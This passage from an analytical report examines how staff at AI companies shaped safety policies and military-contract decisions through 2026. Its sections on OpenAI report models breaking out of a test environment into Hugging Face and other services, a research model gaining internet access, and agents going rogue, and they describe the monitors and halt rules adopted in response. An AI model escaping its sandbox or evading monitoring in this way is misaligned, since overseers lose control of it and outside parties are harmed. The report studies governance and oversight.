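| Policy | When the company may go ahead with weaker safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
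| Anthropic, October 2024 | When another developer has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | When another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to the conditions above |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Whenever it lacks a clear lead and at least one close competitor lacks strong safeguards, although it keeps its existing safeguards |

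Under the 2026 version, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic will at least match them. Anthropic has made no promise to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is probably the most likely situation.

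GovAI points out that the older exceptions had always made the promise conditional. But the exceptions were in a footnote, many people read the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. One outside critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees described the policy as binding on the company. If they believed this, some may have joined or stayed partly because of a promise that was weaker than they thought.

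Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- Its tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either.
- Governments had moved slowly, and politicians had come to care more about competitiveness than safety.
- No company could meet some of the later requirements alone. The research organisation RAND considers its highest standard for protecting model weights, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible".

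Anthropic was blunter with Business Insider. According to Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before reaching the levels at which it expected to struggle, so the promise was never really tested. Its less demanding commitments fared better. In May 2025 the company introduced stricter safeguards for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, at what it considered a reasonable cost, and it has promised to keep them whatever its competitors do. This is roughly what one would expect if the benefits to recruitment and reputation are enough to justify tests and filters but not a pause that might last years.

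Whether the revision made Anthropic less safe is harder to judge. GovAI disliked it at first, but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. It also thought the old policy had given the people assessing a model a reason to find that it hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could force a pause. Mowshowitz, though, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. They had a point, since outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company can revise away when it becomes inconvenient. By 8 July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

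### The employee who led the revision

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the original idea with METR, led the work on the new version. He says he had been pushing for the change for about a year and wished it had come sooner. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that, within two years, its models would reach abilities for which the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to put that protection in place in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's work so much that it had a similar effect. He expected a pause by Anthropic alone to make it look alarmist and help its competitors.

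He also thought the old policy was using safety staff badly. The work on jailbreaks had gone well because the goal was ambitious but achievable. The later goals were so difficult that staff had to choose between projects that were unlikely to succeed and small improvements that would never meet the standard. The new policy therefore requires a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic intends to be difficult but achievable. The company grades its own progress and does not promise to delay a model if it misses its goals.

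Karnofsky's account differs a little from his employer's. He thought the failure of regulation had been clear for some time and presented the revision mainly as a repair of design flaws, whereas Anthropic stressed competition in its statement to the press. The two accounts are compatible, because one of the flaws he saw was a commitment that took no account of competitors. Karnofsky's financial interest in Anthropic is a reason to treat his judgement with caution. But he was also undoing part of what he had helped create, and he accepted personal responsibility for a change he knew would anger people he had worked with for years.

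The best-documented employee pressure on the February revision was in favour of it, which complicates the idea that safety staff defend strict frameworks. Karnofsky pushed for the revision for a year. He may have had to overcome reluctant leaders, or the policy may simply have taken a long time to rewrite because it was long. Either way, employees who care about catastrophic risk can disagree about whether a promise to pause reduces it.

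Some of Karnofsky's colleagues evidently doubted that the roadmap would motivate people as strongly as a threat of delay, since he mentions a fair amount of discussion about this inside the company. But no open letter followed, and no one is known to have resigned over the change. In *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, the blogger andreisavine connects the change with Mrinank Sharma's resignation 15 days earlier, on 9 February, but the dates alone are weak evidence that he left because of it.

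Fear may explain part of the silence. Anthropic's policy forbids non-disparagement terms that would discourage employees from raising safety concerns in public, so such contracts are probably not the reason, but employees could still worry about their shares or careers. Agreement with the company seems a better explanation. Jacob Coxon's description of Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race", quoted when he resigned in September 2026 (Fortune, 2026), supports this. People who believe that Anthropic must stay ahead of less careful companies have little reason to defend a promise that could make it fall behind.

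Under the revised policy, Anthropic promises to share unredacted risk reports with most of its employees, who can object if they think the public version hides something important. Staff can also report breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report, and the board gets a quarterly update on these reports. These rights are useful for enforcing the policy as written, but the policy no longer includes the promise employees might most have wanted to enforce.

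### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team wrote the company's framework in 2023. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. Nobody appears to have lost their job, and senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks.

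OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. Constantin admits that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. She notes that both sides agree the company assigned the work to senior staff by subject. They mainly disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

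The difference could matter for dangers that involve more than one risk area. In an example from OpenAI's own framework, a model that is good at hacking and can also work for long periods without direction might get around the company's monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk. Someone who looks only at hacking might miss this. Jain or the internal advisory group that reviews the separate assessments could bring them together, so the new structure need not be worse. Whether it is worse depends on how much time and authority Jain and the group have, which OpenAI has not explained.

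On 7 August, about a week after the reported reorganisation, OpenAI announced its finding about Astra. Staff were therefore still producing findings that cost the company money, though they may have done much of the testing before the reorganisation. There is no sign that employees publicly protested against the new structure.

### The Hugging Face incident and the August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts thought the company might already have crossed its own red lines. Under the company's framework, a new kind of attack on a well-defended target can qualify a model as Critical.

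According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused any research run in which one of its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then let runs resume one at a time. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 18 August. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

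The framework's first serious test was Astra, a model that had no part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. But OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new controls, which is less than the words "halt further development" suggest. It could do this partly because the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Writing a suitable standard can therefore end the halt, although a separate rule requires the safeguards to be good enough during development. OpenAI seems to have written its standard and started applying it at about the same time. It gave no sign of using its exception for careless rivals.

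The commitment was still expensive for OpenAI, which wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the attack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, or about $20 million for every $100 million spent. That expense will continue for as long as the rule does and will probably soon exceed the cost of the investigation.

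### What the incident forced and what staff added

OpenAI would have had to respond to the attack even if none of its employees had cared about catastrophic risk. Outside victims wanted an explanation, and the company had to think about its stock market listing and regulators in California and the European Union. Any competent company would have investigated, closed the security holes and isolated its test environments better.

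It is less clear that the attack would have forced a pause in training. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta had also admitted that summer to agents going rogue. Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause because its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that had led OpenAI to pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* says Anthropic supported this claim with a 186-page risk report. The cases differ, because OpenAI's agents had done more damage and OpenAI also had Astra to worry about. But the comparison also counts against explaining the pause by staff pressure alone, because OpenAI paused even though a much larger share of Anthropic's employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July.

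Senator Bernie Sanders probably didn't prompt OpenAI's original pause, although TechSpot suggests him as another cause. On 10 August he published a threat of Senate action against companies that failed to slow down. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August and described it in the past tense. If it had finished by then, it had started by 4 August, before the threat. Sanders may still have influenced the announcement or the decision to keep the largest run on hold.

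The same dates are consistent with staff pressure, since 350 OpenAI employees had signed the petition on 28 July. But the petition asked the government to prepare for a slowdown and did not ask OpenAI to stop anything. OpenAI has not said who first proposed the pause. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, defended it to reporters, and OpenAI has since quoted his call for "extreme caution" about the rapid rise of machine intelligence. Because he is one of the company's leaders, his support is better evidence that the leadership agreed with the pause than that staff forced it on them. Altman also seemed alarmed. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

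Staff contributed more clearly to the rating of Astra. That model was not involved in the attack, so OpenAI could have dealt with Hugging Face without taking any action on Astra. Employees had to design the tests, run them and tell their leaders that the results were too strong to rule out the Critical level. Earlier employees had written the rule that made this uncertainty matter. The attack probably also contributed, since an executive who has just apologised to a hacked company will find it harder to dismiss such a result.

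Employees also supplied much of the technical response. OpenAI announced its new monitoring system about four weeks after disclosing the attack. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI probably could not have designed all of this from nothing in a month, but its staff could extend their existing monitoring. That had covered the work the company considered most dangerous, but not every training run in which a model used tools. The company said that its stricter demands for evidence of good behaviour also drew on work already under way.

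The New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attack. If so, at least some employees had already tried to start the process and failed. It would help to know what those warnings contained. If staff had asked for broader monitoring and leaders had refused because of the cost, the attack changed leaders' minds about an existing plan. If the warnings were only general, staff worked out more of the plan after the attack.

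The August rules also gave staff a power they had not clearly had before. When the monitoring system flags a possible serious breach, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas under the framework employees advise and leaders decide, so a worried researcher usually has to persuade someone senior to stop. A junior engineer may still hesitate to interrupt an expensive training run, but would have instructions to do so.

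### The second pause and the November rules

The August measures did not solve the problem. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company set out stricter rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Its most advanced training now runs with no live internet access, and its strongest models constantly test whether the barriers hold. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but this does not include the time someone needs to notice the problem and decide to give the order.

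OpenAI also introduced safety cases and now requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before release. Safety cases are close to what Beth Barnes and her colleagues first wanted from AI companies in late 2022. OpenAI's employees had been developing them before the company adopted them. Jasmine Wang, who helped lead that work, was one of the three safety staff whose dismissals became public as the second pause ended.

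In both 2026 pauses, a model got out of its intended limits, and the company stopped some of its work and then adopted controls that its safety staff knew how to build. This fits the view that employees mainly supply plans that leaders use after a shock. There is much less evidence that staff can make leaders accept expensive safeguards before something goes wrong, and almost none that they have stopped a company from removing a commitment. They may have prevented some changes in private, but outsiders could rarely tell, because a clause that survives an internal argument looks the same as one that nobody challenged.

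Supplying the plan still gives staff substantial influence. For a few weeks after a frightening incident, leaders will accept sacrifices they would normally refuse, but they can only choose from the measures that someone is able to propose. Without its safety researchers, OpenAI might have settled for better network security and a public apology.

The new rules will be harder to protect once the incidents are out of the news and monitoring still takes a fifth of the computing power it covers. Staff who want to keep the 30-minute rule could try to get it into the Frontier Governance Framework, in which OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices fit Californian and European law. The rewritten Preparedness Framework might not protect the rule as well, because it also covers practices the law doesn't require.

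## What happened when staff pressed their employers about present harms?

Employees have also organised against present harms, and at Google they seem to have done so in larger numbers than over catastrophic risk. Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) reports that about 1,000 people had signed a letter against military use of the company's AI by early May 2026. *Pacing the Frontier*, released that July, had 199 signatures from Google employees by the first evening. At OpenAI, more employees signed the July petition than an earlier letter about military use. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* counted just over 450 signatures on that earlier letter, almost 400 of them from Google, which leaves only 50 or 60 from OpenAI. *Pacing the Frontier* had 350 from OpenAI on its first day. These comparisons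 are rough because the counts come from different stages of each letter and OpenAI's leaders had helped to word the July petition.

Most of the best-documented protests concerned surveillance and weapons. Surveillance is a present harm, while weapons raise both present and future concerns. One Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that today's large language models are too slow and big to run inside a drone, and worried mainly about the precedent that loose contracts would set for more capable systems. But the Pentagon was already using AI to analyse drone footage for targeting in 2018, which led to the most successful protest of this kind.

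### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

In March 2018 news broke that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage. The following month employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (the letter is reproduced in part in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*). They also warned that the work would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent". *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) gives 3,000 signatures and *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) gives about 4,000, probably because people kept signing.

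Google defended the contract at first. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*, the head of its cloud business reassured staff at a companywide meeting, and a spokesman said that most people had signed before the company had a chance to explain. Google called its part in the project "non-offensive". About a dozen employees then resigned, and more than 1,000 academics signed a petition of their own. On 1 June, Castelino reports, an executive told staff that Google would not seek to extend the work. Google still planned to continue until the contract expired in 2019.

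Maven is stronger evidence of staff influence than the adoption of any catastrophic-risk framework. Google's leaders defended the contract in public, employees objected, and the leaders then gave up the contract despite its value. No new law required them to, and there is little sign that they had privately wanted to leave.

A week later Google published a set of AI Principles that only partly met the employees' second demand, a ban on all warfare technology. Google said it would not design or deploy four kinds of AI: technologies likely to cause overall harm; weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury; surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms; and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. It also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training,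 recruitment and other matters. Since Google had described Maven as non-offensive, it could have argued that the weapons rule permitted Maven.

Google's principles also covered bias, but more weakly. They listed avoiding "unfair bias" as one of seven objectives, alongside privacy and scientific excellence, but did not name any biased product that Google would refuse to build. Later frameworks similarly set thresholds for biological weapons but none for discrimination.

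The pledge had consequences for a while. In October 2018, Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth $10 billion.

### Why AI staff had so much leverage in 2018

Belfield's study puts Maven among other campaigns by AI researchers and technology workers between 2013 and 2019. Their results varied a lot:

- In April 2018, 50 researchers boycotted KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected project on autonomous weapons with an arms company. The university soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons.
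- In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day over sexual harassment. They helped to end forced arbitration, which had kept complaints out of court, but only for full-time workers.
- Employees of Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce wrote letters against contracts with US immigration and border agencies. Belfield did not count these among the clear successes.

Google employees also wrote a letter against Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Two of them complained in an email that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". A general rule such as the weapons pledge was supposed to spare employees from having to discover each contract and start a new protest against it.

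Belfield credits the successes to a shared culture among AI researchers and to high demand for their skills. Companies could not easily replace the researchers, and those that sold to the public also had to worry about customers. Other conditions favoured employers, since few technology workers belonged to unions and many had signed confidentiality agreements. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. The 16% figure is surprisingly high, and a small survey may exaggerate it.

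It was less clear how long this leverage would last. Estimates of the number of people with AI skills ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and universities were training more. Belfield also thought that newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences might be less united. Another part of the analysis treats the government, company managers and employees as each having held a veto over military AI. Managers and officials had apparently thought they didn't need employees to agree, but they were unlikely to make that mistake again.

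### Bias researchers and ethics teams

Specialists in present harms had less protection than engineers with rare technical skills. Timnit Gebru, a well-known researcher on AI ethics, left Google in 2020, and her departure remained a major concern in the field well into 2021. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) describes her departure as a firing and criticises Google for failing to protect people who were helping to guide its research. It also summarises an article by Alex Hanna and Meredith Whittaker, which suggested that AI workers should form unions, since their skills are hard to replace, and that people outside companies should press lawmakers for real regulation.

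That advice assumes that a company would be reluctant to lose the workers in question. A researcher who can make a model more capable has obvious commercial value, but one who finds fault with a product or tests models for biological-weapons risks may look like an expense, at least until something goes wrong. Studying catastrophic risks therefore did not in itself give staff a stronger starting position, though many of them could also do the technical work that companies were competing for.

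Layoffs in 2022 and 2023 shrank AI ethics teams and the trust and safety teams that deal with abuse on companies' services. This left fewer people whose job was to raise present harms inside companies, while ARC Evals was designing the first catastrophic-risk policies and OpenAI was setting up its Preparedness team. Companies were cutting many other jobs at the time, so the layoffs do not show that they were punishing anyone for complaining. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), a paper on the role of social workers in the technology industry, concludes from the layoffs that ethics workers are vulnerable if their standing depends entirely on one employer.

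The same paper describes a dispute about how much was lost. Some critics see corporate ethics work as a way to look responsible without accepting binding rules, while others warn against dismissing all of it as a performance. If the first group is right, a larger ethics team might not have won larger concessions.

OpenAI has also faced internal objections about harm to users, including concerns about child safety from the safety executive it dismissed in January 2026. Staff had more success that spring when they complained about OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability bill. A wider group of employees made that complaint, and it concerned lobbying, which the company could change without delaying a product.

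### Google withdraws the pledge

Google's weapons pledge was hard to apply well before the company removed it. In 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations. According to TIME, the dispute arose because DeepMind had pledged not to work on military technology, but Google's cloud business was selling DeepMind's AI to governments and militaries. The signers believed these sales broke Google's own rules. They asked for a review of how military customers were using the technology and for a new governance body. Google took no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*.

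On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its AI principles, dropping a pledge that had lasted six years and eight months. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that this came weeks after Pichai and other technology executives had attended President Trump's inauguration. In *Responsible AI*, Google explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing for leadership in it, and that democracies should lead. It promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of each project "substantially outweigh potential risks".

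This test gives staff much less to hold the company to, because they now have to show that Google weighed the benefits and risks badly, usually without seeing the contract. Under the old wording, they could point to a weapon and say that Google had promised not to build it.

In the same post, Google announced a stronger version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which recommended tighter security for the most dangerous models and addressed the risk that an AI system might deliberately undermine human control. Google thus loosened a promise that thousands of employees had fought for and, the same day, added to a framework that no comparable protest had demanded. The decisions may have been unrelated, since the framework was due for renewal before the Paris summit that month and the political climate had shifted in favour of military work. But they show that the number of people behind a commitment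 doesn't reliably predict whether it will last.

### OpenAI and the Pentagon's terms

In early 2026 the Pentagon told AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's existing contract prohibited using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. In late February the Pentagon gave the company a few days to remove both conditions, and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic has challenged this in court.

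Employees at rival companies backed Anthropic in a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", that asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the same two uses. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* reported about 225 signatures at first, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. Some of the employees also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. A separate appeal, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, called on Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's terms and tell workers about the companies' contracts with immigration agencies.

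OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired, even though it had said it shared Anthropic's limits. Nolan reports that staff dissented, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

Employees deserve some of the credit, but it is difficult to say how much, because the boycott cost OpenAI revenue immediately and may have mattered more. It is also unclear how much the concession achieved. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract seemed to offer some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract, so other clauses could undermine the guarantee.

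### Google signs anyway

Google's employees had two months' more warning than OpenAI's. When news of a likely deal leaked in April, around 600 of them asked Pichai to refuse it. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quotes their argument that the only way to be sure of avoiding such harms was to "reject any classified workloads". About 20 directors and vice-presidents signed openly. The demand was stricter than Anthropic's two conditions because the signers doubted that Google could check what the military did on a classified network.

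Google signed the contract and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. The contract says that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Bullock read the contract as also requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that prevented a lawful use. On that reading, Google's terms were weaker than OpenAI's, although Google had more time to negotiate.

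Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had reduced their bargaining power since Maven. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said that Google had learned from it and closed many internal mailing lists and an internal social network that staff had used to organise. Google never clearly told employees about the negotiations, and some had not heard of the letter. About a quarter as many people signed it as in 2018.

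Refusing had also become riskier. Google lost one contract in 2018, but in 2026 it could see that the government had tried to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor. It could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so the military would have capable AI whatever Google did. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks use the same argument to justify their exceptions for when competitors are careless, and it has the same weakness there when every company relies on it.

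The Maven protest still mattered in 2026, in a way its organisers could not have planned. In March the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the contract in 2018, and that the court brief had added to their doubts. Their reluctance may have delayed the deal, or it could equally have made the Pentagon keener on terms that Google could not easily get out of.

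### A proposal without a sponsor

The fullest inside account of the campaign at Google comes from Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who resigned over the deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he says he began in January by opposing Google's sales to US immigration agencies. Google had already ignored a large petition about this, and Turner thought it would not care if 100 ordinary engineers quit. He thought a few hard-to-replace stars, or even one, could sway Pichai.

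Turner chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. He collected about 250 signatures from colleagues asking Dean to oppose the deal, and lined up several senior employees to back Dean if he did. Dean publicly signed the court brief for Anthropic. Because the final contract contained no binding limits, Turner doubts that Dean ever threatened to leave. That inference is plausible but weak, since Dean could have made the threat without changing the contract.

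Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal, with advice from experts in military and surveillance law. It would have worked roughly as follows:

1. Google would rule out some uses in its contracts, such as choosing targets without human control, while allowing others, such as missile defence.
2. A seven-member body appointed by the chief scientist would review contracts. Google Cloud would hold two seats, and the body could delay a contract by no more than 10 days.
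3. Pichai could overrule it, but a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees would reveal that he had.

This is much the same design as a catastrophic-risk framework. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it. Turner says their subordinates liked it but told him to expect no answer for months. Google had signed by the end of April.

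This is one person's account, and he concedes that the policy staff may have had a legitimate reason for the delay. ARC Evals and its allies also brought a detailed proposal to Anthropic in 2023, but Anthropic's leaders already wanted something like it. Dean did not take up a suggestion that he lead the review body, and Turner's draft was of little use without an executive willing to argue for it.

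Turner's efforts to win support from outsiders also failed. At a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, he says, the audience voted almost unanimously by show of hands for a statement in support of Anthropic, but the organisation never issued one. By contrast, more than 1,000 academics had backed the Maven protesters.

Google's internal checks partly worked. Turner reports that the company stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Reviewers know what they are being asked to approve when the bid is for a drone project, but not when they are asked to permit any lawful use.

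### Resignations and the DeepMind union

Google kept the contract, and more people left over it in the following months. In June, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a director had resigned because of it. In October, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, left over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with the researchers who quit that year because they feared AI would turn against humanity. The BBC spoke to several others who had resigned or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

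Dean also left, on 5 August. Turner welcomed his departure as honouring the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connected it with the Pentagon. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes a wider upheaval at DeepMind, in which Hassabis stepped down as chief executive on the same day. If the contract did influence Dean's decision, he left after Google had signed, too late to affect the terms.

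Some of those who stayed have turned to unions, as Hanna and Whittaker had suggested five years earlier. In May 2026 DeepMind employees in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that 98% of the CWU members who voted were in favour, though the vote did not include all staff. The employees wanted Google to restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. They also planned "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on products such as Gemini.

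Talks followed, but the unions felt Google was treating them as a formality. On 12 November they applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, for a ballot whose result would legally bind Google. Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides of the question, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). By 1 December, Steinhorn expected a vote soon, covering about 1,200 people (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026).

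A petition loses force once its signers leave or lose interest, but a recognised union would still exist when the next contract came up. Its members would also be safer acting together than an engineer who refuses a task alone. However, Google could recognise the union and still refuse to restore the pledge. The right to refuse work on moral grounds may be easier to win, because Google could assign the work to someone else and keep the contract.

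The table compares the main collective demands on military use.

| Demand | Number of staff | Concession | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018: cancel Maven and never build warfare technology | About 4,000 signers and a dozen resignations | Google did not renew the contract and pledged not to build AI weapons | Google removed the pledge in February 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024: drop military contracts | Nearly 200 signers | None known | Not applicable |
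| Google and OpenAI, early 2026: refuse mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Nearly 900 signers | Both companies made deals, but OpenAI promised to renegotiate parts of its own | Unclear, because most of OpenAI's contract is secret |
| Google, spring 2026: reject classified work | About 600 signers, later about 1,000 | None; Google signed the contract | Not applicable |
| Google DeepMind in Britain, 2026: restore the weapons pledge, create an ethics body and allow moral refusals | A union bid covering 1,000 to 1,200 staff | Talks, but no voluntary recognition | Undecided in early December 2026 |

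## Why did staff pressure concentrate on catastrophic risk rather than bias or liability?

Large numbers of staff at AI companies have protested about present harms, but mostly about weapons and surveillance. Nearly 1,000 people signed the letter "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. No letter of that size seems to have asked a company to hold back a model because it discriminates, or to accept liability when its product injures someone. OpenAI staff came closest when they complained about the Illinois liability bill, but their complaint was about lobbying. The question is therefore why staff have been silent about bias, injury and copyright.

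Employees may ask for a safeguard because they are frightened, while a company may agree because the safeguard requires little money or effort. Since the demands and the concessions can have different causes, some of the six explanations below account for one much better than the other.

### Selection and the hiring pipeline

OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind set out to build AI that could match or surpass people at most kinds of thinking. People who find that goal realistic are more likely to apply for jobs there, and more likely to worry about what happens if the companies succeed.

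Funders linked to effective altruism have strengthened this tendency by paying people to enter the field. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group critical of the focus on superintelligence, says Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, part of the same movement, lists vacancies at AI companies on its job board. In 2024 it limited its OpenAI listings to safety and security jobs. Some people in the movement wanted those removed too, because they thought a listing looked like an endorsement.

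MATS, a research fellowship, is the best-documented route into the companies. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, fellows get 12 weeks of research, a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget and a mentor, who may work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The programme has taken 446 fellows in four years, and about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. It received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers. In a 2025 survey that 123 alumni answered, 32 credited the programme with better skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Successful alumni were probably more likely to reply, but the answers suggest that the fellowship works partly by introducing fellows to employers, who can then hire those who share their concerns.

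This pipeline is too small to fully explain the focus on catastrophic risk. Eighty percent of 446 is about 357 people, many of whom work for non-profits or governments. If a third of them, about 119 people, had joined the leading companies, they would make up about a third of the 373 safety staff in Olson's count, but less than a tenth of the 1,324 people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by early August 2026. The training also doesn't reliably keep people in safety work. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists two alumni whose jobs at Anthropic involved pretraining, the kind of work that Jacob Coxon later gave up in protest.

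If selection matters, companies whose founders worry about catastrophe should have more worried employees. Anthropic fits this pattern well, since its staff signed the July petition at about three times the rate of OpenAI's and five times the rate of Google's. Google's lower rate also fits, because its leaders are divided. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) found that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risks in interviews, while Google's did not. xAI fits badly. Its founder, Elon Musk, has put the risk of catastrophe as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), yet the company had two or three safety staff and its employees were missing from the petition. Apparently, a founder's worry is not enough unless the company also recruits worried people.

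Selection would also explain less if researchers elsewhere were just as worried, and many are worried. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI, Nolan reports. In a later edition, half the respondents gave 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, who refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the outlook of people who fear extinction. If other sceptics also refused, the survey overstates how worried researchers are.

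Outside experts have a wider range of concerns than the staff letters suggest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their three main concerns for the years to 2030 from 24 kinds of risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. If company employees were typical experts, we would expect petitions about disinformation almost as often as petitions about cyberattacks. There has been no prominent petition about disinformation, so either the companies hire an unusual group of people or employees' concerns change after they join.

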